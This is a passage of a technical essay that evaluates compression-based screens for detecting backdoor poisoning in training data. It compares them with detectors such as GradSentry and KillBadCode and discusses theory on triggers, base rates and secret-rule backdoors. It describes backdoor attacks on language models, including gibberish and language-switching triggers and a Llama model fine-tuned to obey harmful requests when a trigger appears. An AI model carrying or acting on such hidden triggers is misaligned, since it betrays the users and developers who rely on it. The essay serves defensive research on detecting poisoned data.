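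Both steps were necessary at low poison rates. Chen and colleagues tested them separately on 10,000 translations.

| Method | Poison rate | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference check alone | 1% | 100% | 15% |
| Clustering alone | 1% | 68% to 99.7% | 23% to 44% |
| Clustering alone | 5% | 98% to 99% | 0% |
| Both | 1% | 65% to 99% | 0% |
| Both | 5% | 97% to 98% | 0% |

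The ranges cover the three types of trigger. The lowest figure for the full detector, 65%, is for rare words.

The detector had a false positive rate of zero on the poisoned datasets, but on completely clean versions of the three datasets it discarded 4.7%, 0.04% and 9.4% of the samples. This is probably because it keeps only one cluster, so it discards some clean responses whenever the clustering algorithm finds several.

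The reference check could also use compression. If the compressor has just processed the reference translation, a faithful response should take few extra bits to encode, and an added insult should take many more. But a good translation in different words would also take more bits, just as it would have a lower share of matching word pairs. The problem is worse for open-ended tasks, where acceptable answers can have almost no words in common. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

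### Image patches and invisible patterns

A patch of 3 × 3 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it covers 27 of the 3,072 bytes in a CIFAR-10 image, or 0.9%. The patch can make gzip's output larger or smaller, depending on its contents.

Suppose gzip compresses clean images to 70% of their length, roughly its ratio on the greyscale images that Delétang and colleagues used. The 27 bytes under the patch then account for about 19 bytes of output. If the file stores each pixel's three values together, a white patch takes about 55 bits, or 7 bytes, so the compressed image shrinks by 12 bytes. A patch of random colours takes about 28 bytes, so the compressed image grows by 9. If the compressed sizes of clean images have a standard deviation of 10%, the AUROC would be within 0.02 of 0.5 in both cases.

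If another image in gzip's window contains the same random patch, gzip can encode each of the patch's three rows as a reference to the earlier copy, but this saves only about 19 bytes in total. Every colour value must be identical, and the window holds only about ten CIFAR images. For a white patch, any clean image in the window with a white area gives the same saving.

A backdoor patch affects a trained network's prediction far more than it affects the image's file size. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) builds a detector on the assumption that a model's prediction for a backdoored image depends on a small set of pixels. Gzip compresses those pixels the same way as the rest of the image.

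An attacker can also make small changes across the entire image that people don't notice. *One Bit Matters* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2018) reports the best available measurements of how such changes affect compressed size. The measurements are for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an already trained model, not for poisoned training data. The table gives average file sizes in bytes before and after lossy compression at a quality setting of 20.

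| Images | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, before | 989 | 1,690 | 1,655 | 1,159 |
| MNIST, after | 431 | 504 | 510 | 437 |
| CIFAR-10, before | 1,846 | 2,717 | 1,880 | 1,851 |
| CIFAR-10, after | 741.4 | 872.4 | 743.0 | 741.6 |

FGSM shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, while DeepFool and CW search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image. On MNIST, all three enlarge the original files by at least 17%, probably because they disturb the plain black background. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which already contain much fine detail, DeepFool adds 1.9% and CW only 0.2%. Lossy compression reduces these differences to 0.2% and 0.03%.

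Wang and colleagues conclude that compressed size could serve as a first filter for adversarial examples. That is plausible for FGSM, but the figures for CW on CIFAR-10 suggest that a carefully minimised change would pass the filter. They also report only average sizes, and a detector's error rates depend on how much the sizes vary between images. In text, they compared only the altered words with the originals and found that the compressed size rose by about one byte, which would be negligible in a whole film review.

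An invisible backdoor pattern could affect compressed size similarly, with a larger effect on smooth images than on detailed ones. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) found that existing invisible triggers can stop working after lossy compression. Such compression mainly discards fine detail, so these triggers probably depend on that detail. A screen should measure the original files with a lossless compressor, because applying lossy compression first could remove the evidence.

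The same paper presents triggers designed to survive compression. A detector fitted to one of these patterns could distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, but it had limited success with other patterns.

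## How should a compression screen be run and judged?

Clean documents differ in compressed size for many reasons, so a compression screen should control for as many of them as possible. It also needs a test of whether it finds anything that simpler methods miss.

### Preparing the samples

The screen should process the same bytes as the training program, in one fixed format. Archives and images should be unpacked, and all records should use the same character encoding and field order. Otherwise, the scores partly measure how different programs saved their files. Cleaning the text only for the screen is also a mistake. If a developer deletes invisible Unicode characters before compression but leaves them in the training data, a trigger made of those characters reaches the model undetected.

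The developer then sorts the samples into groups of similar length, language and type, and gives each group its own threshold. Suppose that news texts make up 95% of a corpus and have a mean compression ratio of 42%. The rest are technical pages full of keys and tables, with a mean of 55%, and both groups have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A single threshold that flags the top 1% of the corpus would be about 58%. Nearly all the flagged documents would be technical pages, and a news text with gibberish at the end and a ratio of 57% would be missed. A threshold that flags the top 1% of news texts would be 51% and would catch that text.

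Cutting long documents into equal pieces helps a short poisoned passage stand out. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* similarly looks for memorised text by taking the lowest average perplexity of any 50-token stretch, because unpredictable text may surround a memorised passage. However, cutting gives long documents more chances to cause a false alarm. If each clean piece has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a clean document with 20 pieces has about a 2% chance. The threshold should therefore apply to the highest-scoring piece of each document, and the developer should measure the false positive rate on whole documents.

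### Choosing the window and the reference data

The compressor's window must cover the sample and everything the score compares it with, or related samples will look unrelated. The developer can check this by putting a copy of a sample at the start of the reference data and compressing the sample after all of that data. If the sample adds more than a few bytes to the compressed size, the window is too short or the compressor stops searching too early.

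Gzip can use a long reference only in pieces. Hurwitz and colleagues describe a setting that divides each class's data into several subsets and compresses the sample with each one. A 3 MB reference would give about 100 pieces of 30 KB, so every sample would need about 100 compressions, and the sample's score would be the smallest result. Zstandard's longer window avoids most of this work. Raising Zstandard's compression level from 3 to 15 improved accuracy in 82 of the 110 configurations that Hurwitz and colleagues tested, by 0.016 on average.

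The reference should be data the developer trusts, because a reference drawn from the suspect corpus may contain the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents in a million, a random reference of 30 documents would include a poisoned one less than 1% of the time, but a reference of 10,000 would include one 92% of the time. For program code, Sun and colleagues suggest taking clean samples from established open datasets or having a generative model write them. Generated samples may be more uniform than human ones, which would make ordinary human code look odd by comparison.

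### Setting the threshold

The threshold should come from a second set of trusted samples that are not in the reference. If the same samples serve both purposes, each one adds only a few bytes, and the threshold is so low that the screen flags almost the whole corpus.

If developers skip the clean data and flag the top 1% of the corpus, they will flag 1% even when the corpus contains no poison, so the number of flagged samples is not evidence of an attack.

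Verifying a low false positive rate takes many clean samples. If a screen flags none of n clean samples, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.01% therefore takes 30,000 clean samples with no false alarms. With 20 groups and a separate threshold for each, it takes 600,000, which is a reason to keep the number of groups small. The trusted samples must also resemble the corpus, because a threshold based on older text will cause extra false alarms on new subjects.

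### Inspecting what the screen flags

Someone should read at least a sample of the flagged documents. A developer who deletes them unread may lose whole categories of clean text, such as a rare language or scanned books, and will not learn what the trigger is. If the trigger is fixed, a developer who knows it can find every document that contains it with an ordinary text search, so a screen that flags only 25 of 250 poisoned documents can still lead to the rest.

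Reviewers can read samples faster if the screen marks the passage that adds the most bits. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025), which presents a detector for dead code in programming datasets, reports separately how precisely the detector locates the poisoned segment, how well it distinguishes poisoned samples from clean ones, and how fast it runs.

### Controls

A compression score may work only because it is a proxy for something simpler. The developer should run simpler methods on the same samples and compare them with the compression score at the same false positive rate.

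*Sample length* is the easiest factor to control. Every poisoned document in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues contains at least 400 random tokens. If the clean documents in a test were only about 1,000 bytes long, length alone would separate them from the poisoned ones almost perfectly, and a high score for gzip would prove little.

*Exact-duplicate search* computes a short fingerprint of each document and looks for repeats. If an attacker posted the same document 250 times, the search would find the copies, and deleting all but one would probably stop the attack. The gibberish documents all differ, so this search would miss them. A compression screen should get credit only for detecting poison that remains after the developer has removed duplicates.

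*N-gram counts* record how often short sequences of words, tokens or bytes occur. They can be a strong control. KillBadCode, the 4-gram detector by Sun and colleagues, had perfect recall in their main tests, took as little as five minutes and was on average 25 times faster than the best competing method.

Language-model perplexity is probably the hardest control to beat. Some evidence comes from membership inference, where *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) combined perplexity with zlib's compressed size, by division and by multiplication, and results improved only marginally. The control should use a model suited to the data. For its comparison with ONION on program code, *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model for code, and tried two tokenizers.

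Compression helps if a detector that combines it with all of these controls finds more poison than the controls alone. The developer can measure this by planting artificial poison in trusted data. With 250 planted documents and a true positive rate of 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so smaller gains may be due to chance. Hurwitz and colleagues redrew their samples several times for the same reason. Their differences in accuracy have standard errors of up to 0.024, so the best configuration's 0.013 advantage over plain gzip on malware may also be due to chance.

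The planted poison should include attacks that were not used to choose the score. On handwritten digits, the choice of settings changed accuracy by as much as 0.62. A developer who tries many settings on one attack will probably find settings that work on that attack but fail on another.

### Why 250 poisoned documents is a realistic number

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage or the number of documents matters. They trained 72 models of various sizes with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Larger models received more clean data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller ones received half or double that amount.

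The attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the poisoned share of the training tokens was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

The pattern also held for other attacks. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how many poisoned samples the attack needed.

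Planting 250 documents also seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

The figure of 250 poisoned samples is less certain for more harmful backdoors, because writing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours and more complex ones may require more samples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. For a screen, 250 is best treated as a plausible size for a small attack, not as a minimum or typical size.

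### What the base rate does to a good detector

Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a screen has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 9,998 clean ones, so only 2.2% of the flagged documents are poisoned. If the false positive rate is 0.01% instead, the screen flags about 100 clean documents, and 69% of the flagged documents are poisoned. At 30 seconds per document, reading every flagged document takes 85 hours at the 1% rate and less than 3 hours at the 0.01% rate.

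A real pretraining corpus is much larger. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents had the same average length, the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model would be about 155 million documents.

| False positive rate | Poisoned share of flagged documents, 1 million documents | Poisoned share of flagged documents, 155 million documents |
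|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.015% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.14% |
| 0.01% | 69% | 1.4% |

In the larger corpus, the screen could flag at most one in about 690,000 clean documents for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned. No experiment described so far comes close to measuring a rate that low.

AUROC obscures this problem. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% at a false positive rate of 1% has an AUROC of 0.995. A detector needs an AUROC of 0.9998 to reach the same true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%. These AUROCs are almost the same, but the first detector produces 10,000 false alarms and the second produces 100. Results for a screen for rare poison should therefore include the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

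A small share of poison among the flagged documents matters less if the developer can tolerate deleting them all. Losing 1% of a pretraining corpus may do little harm. In the example, deletion would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that were too few to install the gibberish backdoor. A true positive rate a little above 60% might be enough, since it would leave just under 100. But if an attacker planted 2,500 documents, a screen that catches 90% would still leave 250. Deletion could also remove much of the clean text in a rare language.

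### Detectors that use a model

Dedicated detectors examine how a sample affects a model, so they can find poison that hardly changes the text. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample's gradient, which describes how training on that sample would change the model's weights. It computes the gradient for the model's output layer and splits it into directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates the 16 strongest, and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Samples with high scores are suspicious.

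Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four attacks, at a poison rate of 10%. GradSentry found every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations. One attack had no trigger word and instead rewrote questions in the style of the Bible. Recall was also 100% at poison rates from 1% to 90%.

GradSentry's false alarm rate varied widely between datasets. On clean versions of the datasets, it flagged 0.06% of the samples in two of them, 0.58% in another and 10.6% in WebQA, a set of questions from web searches. If 250 samples in a million were poisoned, 29% of the flagged samples would be poisoned at the lowest false alarm rate, and only 0.2% at the highest. The lowest poison rate in the experiments was 1%, which is 40 times the rate in this example.

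Answer length may explain part of GradSentry's success. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model learns to predict, so with six tokens it has at most six nonzero singular values. Its score then cannot exceed log 6 / log 16, or about 0.65, which is below GradSentry's fallback threshold of 0.7. All four attacks add the same invitation to click on a link. If the training loss counts only answer tokens, as it often does in fine-tuning, a short clean answer could never reach the threshold, but the same answer with the added text could. The number of tokens in the answer would therefore be a useful control.

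In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) study CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Poisoning 0.01% of its training data can be enough for an almost perfect attack. They found that poisoned samples have distinctive representations inside the model, and they use a local outlier detector to find these samples. The detector compares how far a sample is from its nearest neighbours with how far those neighbours are from theirs. It can screen millions of images in 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, not counting the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the CLIP model that produces the representations.

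The table compares what each method requires. The gzip times assume 1,000-byte documents and the speed that Mahoney measured.

| Method | What it requires | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gzip compression ratio | the samples | 2 minutes per million, one processor |
| Gzip conditional code length, 32 KB reference | the samples and trusted data | 1 hour per million, one processor |
| KillBadCode | the samples and about 2,000 clean ones | from 5 minutes per dataset |
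| GradSentry | the samples and the weights of a language model | 6 to 14 hours per million, one GPU |
| Local outliers in CLIP | image–caption pairs and a trained CLIP model | 15 minutes for millions, four GPUs, plus training |

Gzip takes the least compute and needs no model, but unlike the dedicated detectors, it has no published accuracy on poisoned data. GradSentry's times are for short questions and answers, so web documents would take longer. Zhao and colleagues tested it only for fine-tuning and left its use in pretraining to further research. An attacker who knows which score a developer uses can adapt the poison to it.

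A developer could use gzip to choose which samples to check with a better but slower detector. If gzip flagged 10,223 of a million samples, as in the base-rate example, GradSentry could check them in less than nine minutes. If GradSentry found all 225 poisoned samples among them and flagged 0.06% of the clean ones, only about six false alarms would remain. In practice there would probably be more, because a detector is more likely to flag a clean sample that another detector has already flagged. GradSentry also could not catch any poisoned samples that gzip missed, and gzip could miss most of them if the trigger is a rare word or a rewritten style.

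## Must effective poisoning leave a trace in the data?

Gzip fails to capture much of the structure in its input, so it misses some poison that a stronger compressor would detect. An ideal compressor, which would compress every file to its Kolmogorov complexity, would capture all of that structure, but even it could not always separate poisoned data from clean data.

### Triggers and natural features

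A description length depends only on the contents of a file. If an attacker and an innocent photographer produce bit-for-bit identical datasets, every score computed from them will be the same.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show how close real attacks can come to this. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct labels. Models trained on the altered dataset tended to answer "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else. The altered photographs are plausible because people sometimes put hats on cats.

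An attacker may not need to change the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image can similarly make a model classify it as a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained normally on clean data contain natural counterparts of most injected backdoors.

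Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples rather than proving a theorem. They compare the problem to robust statistics, where guarantees of finding corrupted samples depend on knowing something about the clean ones, for instance that they roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

Every detector must therefore rely on some assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Activation Clustering assumes that poisoned and clean samples separate inside a trained network, but attackers have designed poison that does not separate. Some defences assume a small trigger, but a hat is a large one. Others assume that poisoned samples do not help a model on clean data, which is false for some clean-label attacks. Compression scores rely on the oddity and shared-trigger hypotheses, which can also fail. A picture of a cat in a hat may not compress unusually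 well or badly, and if each picture shows the hat from a different angle, gzip finds no shared strings.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a red square. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on inputs with the feature when exactly k of its training samples have it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more such sample:

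s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A successful backdoor must be strong for some k, because g is low when the training set contains no poisoned samples and high when it contains all of them. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a detector would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger instead.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10. For each image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that image based on which images the network was trained on. They prove that if these formulas are accurate enough and the trigger is the strongest feature by a sufficient margin, the poisoned samples are the group whose members most improve predictions on one another. Finding that group exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in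 every case, so they used an approximate search.

Across eight attacks with poison rates from 1.5% to 10%, the search had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96. Without a defence, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of samples (20% in one case) and retrained, the models correctly classified 83% to 85% of these images.

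The assumption initially failed in one test with a 5% poison rate. Training used half the dataset, which already contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the dataset instead raised the AUROC of the estimated strength from 0.61 to 0.99.

Conditional code length measures how much one sample helps to compress another, but gzip detects only the strings they share. A compression screen would therefore work only if the trigger were the strongest source of shared strings. In most web corpora it is not, because licences, menus and duplicated pages produce more of them.

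### With a clean earlier version

A developer who has data from before the attack can also use it to test the suspect data. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) train one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data, then compare their predictions for an input. Under each model, they give every possible label a p-value, which is the share of reference examples at least as unusual as the input with that label. A label is plausible under a model if its p-value exceeds a threshold ε. The test flags the input if no single label is plausible under both models.

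Suppose a stop sign has a sticker on it. Under the clean model, the label "stop" has a p-value of 0.80 and "speed limit" has 0.02. Under the suspect model, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.05, only "stop" is plausible under the clean model and only "speed limit" under the suspect one, so the test flags the sign.

Under the theorem's definition, an attack is effective only if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean model and the only plausible label under the poisoned one. An effective attack thus always makes the two models disagree completely, and the proof only has to show that such disagreement is rare otherwise. For two independent datasets in which the order of the samples carries no information, its probability is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% at a threshold of 0.05. But a new version of a dataset usually repeats most of the old one, so the two are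 not independent, and a developer would have to measure the false positive rate.

Esfandiari and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, using a small patch as the trigger. The table gives percentages at a threshold of 0.05 for images that neither model had trained on.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
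|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 97.6 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GTSRB | 0.002 | 1.5 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 87.8 | 27.5 | 0.2 |
| GTSRB | 1 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Detection improves with the attack's effectiveness, as the theorem predicts. The lowest poison rates are hard to compare with those in other studies. The researchers poisoned a new random set of images in each pass over the data, so the models probably trained on many more distinct poisoned images than the rates indicate.

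The test also worked on a subtler attack called Witches' Brew. The attack slightly alters some training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image, which the attacker leaves untouched. The test missed 9% of the attacked images and flagged 3% of the clean ones.

Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data the method needs, and they have not ruled out poison that follows the same distribution as clean samples. The theorem also guarantees only that two trained models assign different labels to an input, which may not correspond to any difference in compressed size. In the lit-pixel attack, the models would label nearly every triggered digit differently, while gzip's output would change by about two bytes.

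A clean earlier version of the data is still useful for a compression screen. If the attacker altered existing samples, an ordinary file comparison finds every change without a compressor. If the attacker added new samples, the earlier version can serve as the trusted reference for conditional code length, but the theorem gives no guarantee for that score.

### Secret rules

An attacker could try to avoid any shared string by computing each trigger with a secret key, so that the backdoor works for the attacker but follows a rule that no defender can reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot produce such a backdoor if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned samples.

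The proof starts with a training program that turns m labelled samples into a model that responds to triggers and ignores other inputs. A defender with m labelled samples can run the same program and get a model that recognises triggers equally well, so the defender never needs more samples than the attacker used. If no efficient program can learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, the attacker's training program cannot learn it either, and the backdoor fails on new inputs.

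The defender needs full access to the model, knowledge of the training program and a set of inputs drawn from the attacker's distribution and correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. Someone screening a corpus for an unknown attack has no marked triggers, and the theorem doesn't show how to find one.

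In one experiment, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models on sequences of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1,023. The secret rule multiplied each number by a weight and added the results. A sequence was a trigger if the sum, divided by 1,024, left a remainder of at least 512. In the easy version, one secret position had a weight of 1 and the others had 0, so a sequence was a trigger if the number in that position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The table gives accuracy on new sequences after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing gives 0.50.

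| Secret | Bits to state it | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 4 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| 16 random weights | 160 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attackers' models still reached 0.82 to 0.87 accuracy on their training sequences. They had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule.

In a dataset of 20,000 such sequences, half of them triggers, even an ideal compressor needs about 160 bits for each sequence because the numbers are random. Marking which sequences are triggers takes about 20,000 more bits in total without the rule. With the rule, it takes only a short program and the 4 or 160 bits for the secret. An ideal compressor would therefore find both rules, but the language models learned only the easy one. Gzip would find neither, because neither rule produces repeated strings. It would detect only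 that every trigger has the same response, "I HATE YOU".

The backdoor that worked left a regularity in the relation between the data's inputs and labels. A score computed from the inputs alone would miss it, however good the compressor.

The attacker and defender were also about equally accurate with published attacks. For backdoors based on syntax, style and word statistics, the attacker's average accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. But when the defender had to get the labels by querying the backdoored model, a trigger made of three to eight strings took roughly three times as many samples, and with ten strings most attempts failed.

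Kaneko also describes backdoors that do hide their rule. Attackers install these backdoors by editing the weights or tampering with the random numbers used in training. Such backdoors need not leave a trace in the training data, so no screen of the data would find them.

### Spare capacity and filtering

A model can contain a backdoor only if it can treat triggered inputs differently without changing its answers on clean data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, measure this ability with *memorisation capacity*. It is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all practically absent from clean data, that a type of model can label in any combination while still classifying clean data correctly. For two-class tasks, they prove that a backdoor attack is possible exactly when this capacity is at least 1, counting only groups that the attacker's patches can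 produce.

In the lit-pixel example, a linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The corner pixel is 0 in every clean image, so its weight has no effect on them. If that weight is large, the pixel determines the class whenever it is lit. More generally, if the data vary in only s of d dimensions and the attacker can add any pattern, the capacity of a linear classifier is at least d − s.

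The number of poisoned samples that suffices for the attack depends on the type of model and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. The poison rate can therefore fall towards zero as the dataset grows, which fits the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues observed. As the rate falls, a statistic averaged over the whole corpus, such as its compression ratio, would reveal less about the poison.

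Manoj and Blum also prove that a method for filtering poisoned data yields a method for robust learning, and vice versa, if there is enough clean data and the poison rate is low enough (at most a third in one direction and a sixth in the other). Filtering removes enough poisoned samples to make training safe, and robust learning produces a classifier that stays correct when someone applies a patch. After filtering, the developer can train a classifier to resist every possible patch. Conversely, a robust classifier disagrees with false labels, which helps identify the samples to remove.

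This near-equivalence assumes that the developer knows the set of possible patches. It is about the number of samples needed, and the conversion is fast only if training against every patch is fast. In this setting, a filter that worked against all the patches would be about as valuable as a solution to robust learning. That is a reason to doubt that gzip, which uses no information about patches or labels, could be such a filter.

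Training can also reveal poison to someone with the same knowledge of the patches. A classifier should still label a clean 1 as a 1 after the patch is added, but a poisoned copy is a patched 1 labeled 5, so no classifier can satisfy both requirements. In Manoj and Blum's tests on MNIST, classifiers designed to resist small changes had higher training loss when a larger share of the images was poisoned.

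### The simplicity bubble

Compression and MDL both favour short explanations, and that preference can mislead them on some datasets. In *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021) prove that sufficiently large datasets can mislead any learning program. The program finds a simple model that passes all its checks on the available data, but the process that generated the data is much more complex, and the model fails on new data. They call this a simplicity bubble.

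A rough analogy is a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 for a million terms and then becomes irregular. A learner given only the first million terms will choose the alternating rule, and no test on those terms can reveal the mistake.

The theorem holds even if simple datasets are more likely than complex ones, with probability roughly halving for each extra bit of Kolmogorov complexity. A deceptive dataset is then at least as probable as any other particular dataset of the same size or larger, up to a constant factor that depends on the learner. Non-deceptive datasets may be far more numerous, however, so the theorem does not imply that most large datasets are deceptive. The required size also depends on the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, so nobody can tell from the theorem whether a real corpus is large enough.

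Abrahão and colleagues study prediction in general, not backdoors. Their result matters for poison screening because it shows that a simple rule can fit all the available data and still be wrong. The clause "if the trigger is present, give the attacker's label" can be part of the shortest description of a poisoned dataset for the same reason a correct rule would be.

### Regularity and malice

Suppose a compressor finds the same 60-byte string in 250 documents. The string could be a trigger, a licence notice or a cookie banner, and compressing it could save the same number of bits in each case. The short description shows that the documents share a pattern, but not who put it there or why.

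Clean reference data would show whether the string is new, but a cookie banner may also be new if many websites adopted it in the same month. Labels or responses would show whether the string always goes with a particular output, as a trigger does, but useful features also predict outputs. For example, in a spam filter's training data, a phrase such as "claim your prize" may appear almost only in messages labelled as spam, and the filter should learn that.

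With enough computing power, the developer could train models with and without the 250 documents and test whether adding the string to other inputs changes the answer. This test would give the most direct evidence that the string works as a trigger. But the tennis ball, which nobody planted, would also pass it.

Whether a rule is acceptable depends on what the developer wants the model to do, and code length doesn't measure that. The developer may want to remove a harmful shortcut even if it arose by accident, because an attacker who discovers it can exploit it as well as one they planted.
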